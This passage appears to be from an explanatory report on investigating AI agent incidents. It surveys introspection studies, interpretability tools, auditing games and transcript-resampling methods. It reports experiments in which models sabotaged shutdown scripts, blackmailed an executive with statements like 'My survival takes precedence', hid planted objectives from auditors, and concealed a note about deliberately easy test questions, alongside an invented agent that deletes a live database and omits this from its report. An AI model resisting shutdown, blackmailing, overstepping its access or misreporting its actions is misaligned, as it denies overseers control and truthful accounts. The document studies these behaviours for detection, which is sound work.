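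This separation fits the results of *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which injected 821 concepts into a Qwen and a Llama model. Neither model reported an injection in any of the 80 control trials run in total, but both often noticed a real injection and then named the wrong concept, commonly guessing apples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even correct detection amounts to introspection, since a model might respond to an irregularity without representing it as a state of its own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) supports this view by citing evidence that models can't reliably tell an injection from a manipulation of the text they are reading. If the same limits apply outside the laboratory, an agent might truthfully report that something about the database had seemed wrong, but invent what it was.

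Models can also fail to report what they detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* suggests that post-training, which teaches a model to refuse some requests, also teaches it to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

These rates show that a denial is weak evidence against an injection. Suppose an experimenter starts at 50% that there was an injection, and the unmodified model says it detects nothing. It says this in 89.2% of trials with an injection and in every trial without one, so her estimate should fall only to 47%. A denial from the modified model should lower her estimate from 50% to 28%, and a yes should raise it from 50% to 90%. None of these figures carries over to a real incident, where nobody has injected anything. Lindsey says it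 is unclear how his results apply to natural conditions.

### Training a model to explain

Li and colleagues took a more direct route than waiting for self-knowledge to emerge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), they used existing interpretability methods to work out correct answers to questions about a target model, then trained other models to give those answers. There were three kinds of question:

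- What sort of text activates a given direction in the target's activations?
- How would the target's output change if an experimenter replaced some of its activations with those from another prompt?
- How would the output change if certain words, such as a hint, were missing from the prompt?

The last of these is close to what a reviewer would ask about the 41 connections.

In the main results, which concern the first question, a trained copy of the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 76.2 out of 100 for how well its descriptions matched the reference ones. An untrained copy scored 40.1. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same task, scored 70.3, and a Llama model almost nine times the target's size scored 74.1 at best. The trained copy's lead was much larger on whole activations, which the training had not covered. It scored 49.7 there, on a different scale, compared with 33.8 for the larger Llama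 and 21.1 for Qwen.

The copy's advantage seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, much as Song and colleagues' objection would predict, although Li and colleagues interpret it as privileged access. Close relatives of the target did about as well as its copy. The previous version, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and the chat version of the target scored 77.1. A developer that can no longer run the exact model from an incident might therefore get nearly as good an explanation from a close relative, at least for questions of this kind.

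The trained copy can be no more trustworthy than the methods that supplied its answers, since it learns to reproduce their mistakes as well as their successes. But training a separate copy has the advantage of leaving the model it explains unchanged. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which argues that models' statements about themselves are mostly generic, trained models to predict their own tendency to agree. Every model became far better at this, but the training also changed how much they agreed. If a developer trains a model after an incident to explain its own conduct, the model may no longer behave quite as it did during the incident.

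High scores after training can also mislead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites a version of Qwen2.5-32B that developers trained to notice injections, which detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. The paper cautions that such training may install a mechanism for that one task and reveal nothing about a general ability. A reviewer would want to see the trained model correctly answer questions like hers in cases where the answer is already known.

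### Remembering or working it out again

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's explanations to get worse with delay, because people forget what was in front of them when they chose. Delay alone doesn't affect a language model this way. As the model writes each new token, it can use the activations from all the earlier tokens in its context, and rerunning it on the same context a week later produces practically the same activations. The model may therefore have access to some trace of the original computation, but it may still only infer a reason from the text.

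Lindsey tested whether a model uses its earlier activations when asked about a previous reply. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it was an accident. But when he injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the forced reply, the model tended to say it had meant to say "bread". He also injected the pattern for some other word, to check that interference alone wasn't the cause. Injecting "bread" after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model was evidently using its earlier activations, which someone reading only the text could not have done.

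*Latent Introspection* (2026) supports this with an open Qwen model. The researchers applied the injection only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so any later sign of detection had to come from stored activations.

In Lindsey's experiment, when the model accepted "bread" as its own word, it also made up a story about why the word had come to mind. In one run it found the story bizarre and backed away from it. In another, the story was more plausible and the model asserted it confidently. The model could check whether an output fitted its earlier activations, but it invented the reason for the output. Similarly, an agent may correctly report that it meant to delete the database but give the wrong reason for wanting to.

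Some processes may leave no record that a model can use to explain them later. Lindsey notes, from earlier work that he led, that models can fail to describe correctly the internal mechanisms they use for calculations. A model has been trained on many explanations of how to add two numbers by carrying the one, and can repeat them however its own network got the sum. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people who have just recalled their mother's maiden name can't say how they did it, and usually admit that it just came to them. A model may be more likely to give an explanation anyway, because it has learned what explanations look like.

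A reviewer can accidentally make it impossible for the agent to remember. If she questions a different model, the original activations are gone, and that model can only interpret the transcript. The activations are also gone for anything that context compaction removed and for written reasoning that the software drops before the next turn. The agent may still answer in the first person and past tense, as in "I saw the connections and assumed they were stale", so she can't tell from the wording whether it is remembering or inferring from the transcript.

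### How the question changes the answer

In the word-pair study, hardly any students named the word pairs when Nisbett and Wilson asked an open question. When they asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect, but the direct question did not make the students more accurate. For some words, nobody who had been influenced said so, and for others, up to 2.4 times as many students claimed an influence as had probably been influenced.

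Models are similarly sensitive to wording. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injection, it said yes 20% of the time with nothing injected and 42% of the time with a concept injected. A yes was therefore about twice as likely with an injection as without one, and only two of the 50 replies under injection showed any sign that the model had noticed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tried seven versions of its question. One that described injected thoughts as strong associations, "on the tip of your tongue", produced more false alarms and fewer correct detections than the standard wording. Two others still produced moderate detection and no false alarms. One of these told the model to be conservative, and the other offered it something else to talk about if it detected nothing.

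*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* warns that the injection itself may push a model towards answering yes. Lindsey checked for this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and found no increase in yes answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* did find signs of such a bias for particular prompts and layers, so the bias should be measured for each model and question.

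A reviewer who asks "You noticed that the database was live, didn't you?" reveals her suspicion to the agent. A model that tends to agree with users may accept her theory and supply details to support it. She would do better to begin with an open question, before she mentions the connections. She could then put each later question to a fresh copy of the transcript, so that one answer can't influence the next.

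She can then ask the opposite question. In an invented example, she reruns the agent 100 times from the end of the transcript for each question. It says yes 80 times when asked whether it knew at the time that the database was live, and 75 times when asked whether it believed at the time that the database was the old copy. Both can't be true of the same deletion, so most of the agreement comes from how the questions are worded. If the agent instead says yes 80 times to the first question and five times to the second, its account at least stays the same whichever question she asks. She should still put both questions to an unrelated model that has read the same transcript. If that model gives the same answers about as often, the agent may also be relying only on the transcript.

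## Tests of interpretability tools where the truth is known

A reviewer who works for the developer can examine the agent's activations from the moment it ran the command. These don't depend on what the agent can or will say about itself, but they are numbers that a tool has to translate into concepts before anyone can use them. Researchers test these translations much as they test written reasoning, by setting up cases in which they already know the answer.

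### How the tools read activations

A probe looks for one concept that a researcher has chosen. To build one for "this database is live", she collects activations from runs in which the agent knew that a database was live, and from runs in which it knew that it was not. She then finds the weights, w, and the constant, b, that best separate the two groups. For any activation, h, the probe gives

probability that the concept is present = σ(w · h + b)

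The term w · h multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds the results, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups, which may not be what the researcher intended to detect. If the word "production" appeared in all the live examples and none of the others, the probe may only be detecting that word.

A sparse autoencoder needs no concept chosen in advance. It approximates each activation as a sum of directions, called features:

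h ≈ ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, and each f is a number, zero or higher, that gives the feature's strength in this activation. Training looks for directions and strengths that minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero for any given token. A person or another model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example as "concealment". The label is an interpretation and can be wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that the features can also miss concepts unpredictably.

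An attribution graph estimates how much each active feature contributed to one output. It uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a feature became slightly stronger. The graph therefore gives some evidence about cause, unlike a probe or a list of features, but it can't include a concept that none of the features represent.

The template lens, or T-lens, scores single words. Researchers average the activations that come just before a given word across a large collection of text, then measure how closely the activation they are examining resembles that average. Anthropic used the T-lens alongside NLAs in its September 2026 assessment of four security incidents.

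Other tools describe activations in sentences. In LatentQA, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations. They then train a second model, the verbaliser, to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the assistant is using. The researchers know the right answer because they chose the instruction. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this training to about a million examples, including yes-or-no questions about a text and predicting the words just before or after an activation. They call the trained model an activation oracle. A reviewer could give one the activations from the deletion and ask whether the agent thought the database was in use.

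### The natural language autoencoder

LatentQA and activation oracles can learn only from cases in which someone knows what the activations contain. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a short introduction to the method, explains that NLAs avoid this requirement by testing whether a second model can recover the activation from its description. Training repeats a loop:

1. The verbaliser, which starts as a copy of the model under study, receives one activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long.
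2. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the same model's earlier layers, receives only the description and computes an activation from it.
3. The training software compares the two activations. It rewards the verbaliser for a small error and adjusts the reconstructor to make the error smaller next time.

Researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

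Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation and h̄ is the average of all the activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loop does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. They are readable mainly because the researchers first train both halves of the NLA on guesses written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is given snippets of text and describes what a model might represent internally while processing them. In early experiments without this initial training, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose.

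An NLA also needs no question, so a reviewer can't lead it as she might lead an agent. This helped Anthropic investigate an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model replied, and even before the user mentioned vodka. They suggested the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers looked for a cause and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an oracle asked whether the model thought the user was Russian could have just guessed yes.

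The method takes a lot of compute because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every token it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A reviewer of a run that lasted hours would have to choose which moments to read.

### How often NLA descriptions are true

Many statements in an NLA description are about the text the model was reading, so anyone with the text can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such statements from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge each one. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, reports that 64% of statements about the theme of the text were correct, compared with 28% of those about named people, places or works and 24% of those about details. The errors were usually related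 to the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Longer training left the rate of false statements roughly unchanged. A statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The reconstructor was less useful for telling true statements from false ones. Deleting a true statement from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so the researchers call this test a weak check on any single statement.

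These percentages don't show how often an NLA is right about what a model believes. Suppose a description of the database agent reads "the assistant knows customers are connected and proceeds anyway". The reviewer can check the tool output to see whether customers were connected, but nobody has measured the accuracy of statements like "proceeds anyway", because nobody has the right answers to compare them with.

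*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how well the reconstruction score indicates whether an NLA's descriptions are true. It compared NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, that differed only in the guesses their training started from. For one NLA, Claude wrote deliberately false guesses. After training, that NLA scored 0.68, against 0.70 for a normally trained one, although only 0.7% of its statements were plausible, so an NLA can score well when its descriptions are almost entirely false. Even in the normally trained NLA, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

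One explanation is that the false descriptions still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on that word. Another is that the false statements were related to the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to decode. Training did remove useless material. When the researchers added a sentence to every guess saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the NLA dropped it within 100 steps. The model was small and the training data limited. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate, even though its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. A developer therefore can't cite the reconstruction score as a measure of accuracy.

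### Whether a description adds anything to the text

A verbaliser could also succeed by working out what the text was and answering from that, as any reader could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions from earlier verbaliser studies, such as which currency a country uses. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who trained models to explain their own computations.) A Llama model given the original text and no activations scored 64% on average, the same as the LatentQA verbaliser with activations. For a Ministral model, the scores were 68% with the text alone and 61% for the verbaliser.

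They then trained a model on facts about invented people, which the verbaliser couldn't have learned elsewhere. When a person's country fitted the stereotype suggested by the name, the verbaliser named the country correctly 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that names no longer predicted the country, it was right 3% of the time, and when the names and facts were pure fantasy, it was never right. In the opposite experiment, the verbaliser had learned the facts but the model under study had not. A verbaliser that read the model faithfully should have scored zero, but this one gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, so it was evidently describing its own knowledge.

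In the database case, a verbaliser might infer from traces of the text in the activations that the database was live, then report this inference as something the agent knew. The report would look like evidence from inside the agent but have the same weakness as an outsider's reading of the transcript.

*Activation Oracles* partly answers this objection. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word was not in the text, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models like these. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed hidden instructions that it had decoded from its prompt, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Activations can evidently supply information that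 the text doesn't. However, on one of the three kinds of secret, the oracle did worse than a method that needs no access to activations, in which the model continues a user's message that begins "The secret is".

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports frequent false answers even after improved training. Asking repeatedly helped. In the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the words on which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but fewer than a fifth of cases reached that level of agreement.

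Repeating a question can't remove a constant bias. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" whatever the question is. On a test for whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, the same as chance. But it assigned a higher probability of "yes" to a case with flattery than to a case without it about 83% of the time. A reviewer who read only the oracle's answers would have missed the information in its probabilities. Bauer and colleagues also caution that in many settings a reviewer could learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

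### Audits of models with planted secrets

An auditing game tests whether the tools help an investigator reach the right conclusion. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. In the best-known game, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model had learned about a list of supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. It had also learned to exploit those biases and to hide this. One supposed bias was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate.

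Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four human teams uncovered the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The game doesn't show how much the activations contributed, because a team could find the answer by searching the data. In a later version by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents acting as investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the documents that described the biases, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder was in effect a complicated way of searching for incriminating documents.

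The researchers therefore repeated the audit with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder that were both trained only on general text. Agents with the NLA could identify the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data, whereas the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. The NLA started as a copy of the model with the secret, so its weights held the relevant knowledge from the beginning. The test is still fair, since a developer would also start from its own model. But the result depended on the layer: the successful NLA was trained just before the midpoint of the network, while one trained two-thirds of the way through produced text about individual biases but never about reward models. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the incriminating documents, found the answer almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no further benefit.

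*AuditBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and 14 hidden behaviours. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and another writes code that passes its tests by including the expected answers. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

| What the investigator could do | Success rate |
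|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and see replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, and use a helper model that starts the target's replies in many different ways | 51.6% |
| Chat, and use a helper model that has the target continue many different pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

Only the method in the second row required access to activations. Other internal tools did better than honesty steering, but none matched the best methods that use only text. Their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the secret behaviour into the model and how they had trained the model not to confess it. On models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and then received the milder of two kinds of training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the tougher kind, they lowered it by more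 than three percentage points.

An investigator can miss the right clue even when a tool provides it. In the model that cheats on its tests, features about the input and output formats of programming contests were active, but the agents kept asking it general questions about puzzles. Clues did help with a model that hid its hostility to AI regulation. Chatting alone exposed the hostility in 1 of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government raised that to 8, and activation oracles raised it to 14. A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of such clues, as Sheshadri and colleagues also suggest.

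A simple probe may be better than either of these tools at detecting a concept that a reviewer can name in advance. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoder features were worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training, and made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority. Peng and colleagues replied the same year that such results are evidence against using the features to detect known concepts, but do not rule out using them to discover unknown ones. The regulation example is consistent with that reply, although *AuditBench* found little benefit from sparse autoencoders overall. Bauer and colleagues failed to train an oracle that beat simple probes on a set of narrow tasks.

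The investigator in these games has to find a habit that the model shows repeatedly, and can confirm a guess by provoking that habit. An incident reviewer already knows what the agent did and wants to know what it registered in a single run. The success rates in these games therefore don't measure how often a reviewer would be right.

### When a "concealment" feature is active

Suppose a feature labelled "concealment" is active just before the database agent writes its final report, which doesn't mention the deletion. The feature could be active because the agent is planning to hide what it did, because it has just read a company policy against concealing data loss, because it suspects somebody else of hiding something, or because it considered leaving the deletion out and then forgot to include it. Even if a tool correctly finds the concept in the activations, this shows only that the model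 represents concealment, which it may do when reading about it as well as when acting on it.

The following invented figures show how often the feature is active in test runs where researchers know whether the agent set out to hide a deletion.

| | Agent hides the deletion | Agent does not hide it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is in its context | 92% | 90% |
| The policy is not in its context | 70% | 5% |

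If the policy was not in the context during the incident, the likelihood ratio is 14, and an active feature should raise a reviewer's estimate from 50% to 93%. If the policy was in the context, the ratio is about 1.02 and her estimate should hardly change, even though the tool worked correctly in both cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same ambiguity in real transcripts. They used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, and checked 50 ordinary coding sessions for comparison. The NLA descriptions mentioned evaluations in two of these sessions, and in both the user and the model were designing evaluations.

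In another case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The timing is evidence against a plan made in advance, but the model may still have decided to leave out the conflict as it wrote the answer.

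### A matched control

An interpretability result is weak evidence until someone has run a control by applying the same method where the concept should be absent. Adebayo and colleagues showed this in 2018 with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, and some popular methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have been explaining what the network had learned. Yona and Greenfeld objected in 2021 that the choice of images and tasks had influenced the result, which is a criticism of this particular control, not of the need for one.

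*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same case against newer tools. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people, and a standard analysis found apparently meaningful activity in its brain. The scanner had measured thousands of points, and some crossed the threshold for statistical significance by chance. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. An explanation of a trained network may still be correct, but its plausibility isn't enough to show that. The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty, and testing them against alternatives.

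The salmon problem arises whenever a reviewer searches a long transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of falsely mentioning a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of innocent transcripts would be flagged with 50 tokens and more than 99% with 5,000.

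A control should match the incident in everything except the factor being tested. To check the test-suspicion readings, the researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look like ordinary requests while keeping the task the same. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab. The rewritten prompts produced as many flags as the originals or fewer in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance. This supports using the readings to compare conditions, but the researchers warn against interpreting a rate of 20% as a 20% belief that the prompt is a test.

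For the database agent, a good control would keep the policy, the tools and the wording of the task the same, but use a database that really is an old copy. If "concealment" is just as active when the agent has nothing to hide, the reading from the incident is not evidence of the agent's intentions.

### Agreement between independent tools

In the calculator case, two different kinds of interpretability tool pointed to the same explanation. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph built from sparse autoencoder features also showed an early answer ending in 91 influencing the output more strongly than the calculator's 492. Anthropic treats agreement between an NLA and the T-lens as meaningful evidence that the activations encode a concept, but it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up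 answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when the tools are more independent. Ten descriptions from one NLA all reflect the same training and tendencies. A T-lens reading and an NLA description come from different methods but may use the same activation, and both will respond to a word such as "hidden" in the text. Both can therefore correctly indicate that concealment is represented without showing whether the agent was reading about it. Agreement is also easier on broad themes. In the tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, sparse autoencoder features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, but the descriptions were often more specific than the features could confirm.

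### A causal test by steering

To find out whether a concept affected what the model did, researchers change the concept and see whether the behaviour changes. Steering adds a direction, v, to an activation:

new h = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The constant α sets the size of the change relative to that of the original activation. Lindsey's injected thoughts, described earlier, were a form of steering, but here the purpose is to test an explanation.

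Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and used the difference as a steering direction. Adding this direction at a single token made odd answers more common, and was more effective than adding a random direction. The edit left the words "odd" and "even" unchanged, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than simply promoting one kind of answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

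A failed attempt at steering doesn't rule out that a concept influenced a model's output, because the concept may matter at a layer or token that the reviewer didn't change. In one test, researchers tried to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse" in a rhyming poem. Steering worked about half the time in Opus 4.6, but replacing the whole activation with an edited one had no effect. Replacement worked consistently in the older Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

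Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that a successful intervention can also mislead. Changing activations along a chosen direction can alter a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway. The direction then appears to explain the behaviour although the model doesn't ordinarily use it, which they called an illusion. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also rule out explanations that researchers have good reason to accept. Both arguments are reasons to compare the altered runs with the model's normal operation before calling a direction the cause.

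Steering is least trustworthy as a way to extract a confession. When researchers steered the *AuditBench* models towards honesty, the models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, and investigators wasted time on them. A reviewer should instead measure how steering changes what the agent does. She could weaken the "concealment" direction just before the final report, rerun the agent 100 times, and count how often it discloses the deletion. Suppose it does so in 10 runs without steering and in 70 with it. If steering with a random direction of the same size also produces 70, the disturbance alone changed the report. If the random direction produces 12, she has evidence that the concept helped to keep the deletion out of the report.

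## Replaying and editing transcripts to find what caused an action

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but anyone who can send the model text can run a similar test by editing a transcript and resampling from it. This test doesn't rely on the agent's explanation of itself or on a tool that interprets its activations.

### The procedure

Suppose the database agent deleted the live copy, and the engineer's instructions had mentioned a release due in an hour. The reviewer suspects that the deadline made the agent skip its checks. Her colleague thinks it misread a server name and would have done so anyway. She can test this in six steps:

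1. Choose a starting point. It should come before the agent wrote anything about the deadline, because those remarks would otherwise stay in the context.
2. Write down what each explanation predicts. If the deadline mattered, removing it should make deletions rarer. If the agent only misread the name, removing it should change nothing.
3. Edit one thing, which here is the sentence about the release.
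4. Sample many continuations from both the original and the edited transcript.
5. Grade every continuation by the same rule, preferably without knowing which version it came from.
6. Compare the two rates.

In this invented example, the agent deletes the live database in 45 of 100 runs with the deadline and 20 of 100 without it. The estimate and its uncertainty are

difference = 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

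standard error = √(0.45 × 0.55/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) ≈ 0.064

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 12 to 38 percentage points. The deadline very probably contributed, but the colleague may be partly right, since the agent still deleted the database in 20 runs without the deadline. If the reviewer had used only 20 runs per version and found the same rates, the interval would have been −3 to 53 points, and she couldn't have ruled out that the deadline had no effect.

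Karvonen and colleagues automated the whole procedure, including the choice of explanations to test. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return in 26 of 30 responses. After an investigating agent renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A complete investigation cost $1 to $2. They also asked a separate model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone, so these tools are a poor substitute for running the edit.

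### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. They might have been trying to preserve themselves, or they might have been given two conflicting instructions without being told clearly which took priority.

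Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tested these explanations in July 2025. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites their study in its list of ten benign explanations.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions warn of a shutdown and tell the model to allow it | 84% |
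| The instructions say that allowing the shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| As above, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown, and it comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two versions best distinguish between the explanations. A model that resisted in order to survive should have resisted more when it faced deletion, and should have resisted even after finishing its task. Gemini did neither, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions.

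The edit that raised compliance from 84% to 100% changed more than one thing. It also told the model to keep requesting problems, because in some runs the model had done nothing, apparently believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The 7% also depends on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's strict rule, which counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even submitting answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

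Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown but did not end it. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, its firmest wording told models that allowing the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wordings in their own environment and found them less effective than the ones they had written themselves. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Surprisingly, models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

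Such sensitivity to wording makes a strong survival drive unlikely, though the model could still have a weak one that clear instructions override. Shutdown resistance is a concern even without a survival drive, because a model might disable a shutdown script just to finish its maths problems, and almost any unfinished task could give it the same reason.

### Which sentences of reasoning matter

Resampling can also test the written reasoning, one sentence at a time. Researchers rerun the model from just before a sentence, keep the runs in which it writes something with a different meaning, and compare the outcomes with those of runs that kept the sentence:

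importance = D(outcomes without the sentence ‖ outcomes with it)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A fall from 45% to 20% would give a divergence of about 0.14. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences that set out a plan or deal with uncertainty had more influence than those that calculate or recall a fact. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with the lines where the agent chooses what to do next.

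An idea deleted from a model's reasoning often comes back a few sentences later, which makes it look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning, then measured the effect of removing it. They applied this to a scenario in which an agent learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the agent. Four reasoning models sometimes blackmailed the executive, and some wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

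Self-preservation statements like that one had little measured effect on the blackmail, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. It took only one to four attempts to keep them out, and their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, equivalent to a change of a few percentage points at most. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. The researchers don't claim to have ruled out self-preservation, since a model could act on it without writing about it. A line in the prompt may have mattered far more than these statements. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment in which Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider what the situation implied for the agent's ability to pursue its goals, and blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%.

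Macar and colleagues also compared ways of inserting a thought, such as a doubt about the plan. Inserting sentences they had written or copied from other models had almost no effect on how often the models blackmailed. When they resampled until the model expressed the doubt in its own words, blackmail fell much further, in some cases to zero. A reviewer who types "wait, is this the live database?" into an agent's reasoning and sees no change may therefore wrongly conclude that doubt would not have stopped the agent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model's own sentence may contain a change of plan as well as a doubt.

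### Edits to cases of agent misbehaviour

Aditya and Gerson used the method on an apparent deception by DeepSeek R1. While taking a maths test, the model found a note from a "previous instance" of itself. The writer of the note said it had made the questions too easy so that nobody could properly assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterwards whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs.

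R1 might have been acting on an objection to weapons, or trying to stay consistent with what it took to be its own earlier conduct. The researchers kept the reason for the tampering but attributed the act to a whistleblowing developer, and the rate fell to 7.4%. In other models, it fell by half at most. They also checked whether R1 simply thought the note was outside the scope of the question. When the note said the previous instance had tampered for fun, R1 concealed it in only 1 of 86 runs.

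Keeping sentences about the previous instance out of R1's reasoning lowered the rate only to 33.0%. We would expect this smaller drop if the note also influenced R1 in ways R1 didn't write down, but the two edits differ too much to compare exactly.

The same researchers' experiment with a funding pitch shows how testing one cause at a time can mislead. Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65% of runs. Replacing the ethically troubling content lowered this to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered it only to 59%, which seemed to be no real difference. But after the researchers removed several other reasons to disclose, the same move lowered the rate from 19% to 3%. The stronger reasons had been enough to prompt disclosure without the Myanmar location, which hid the location's effect.

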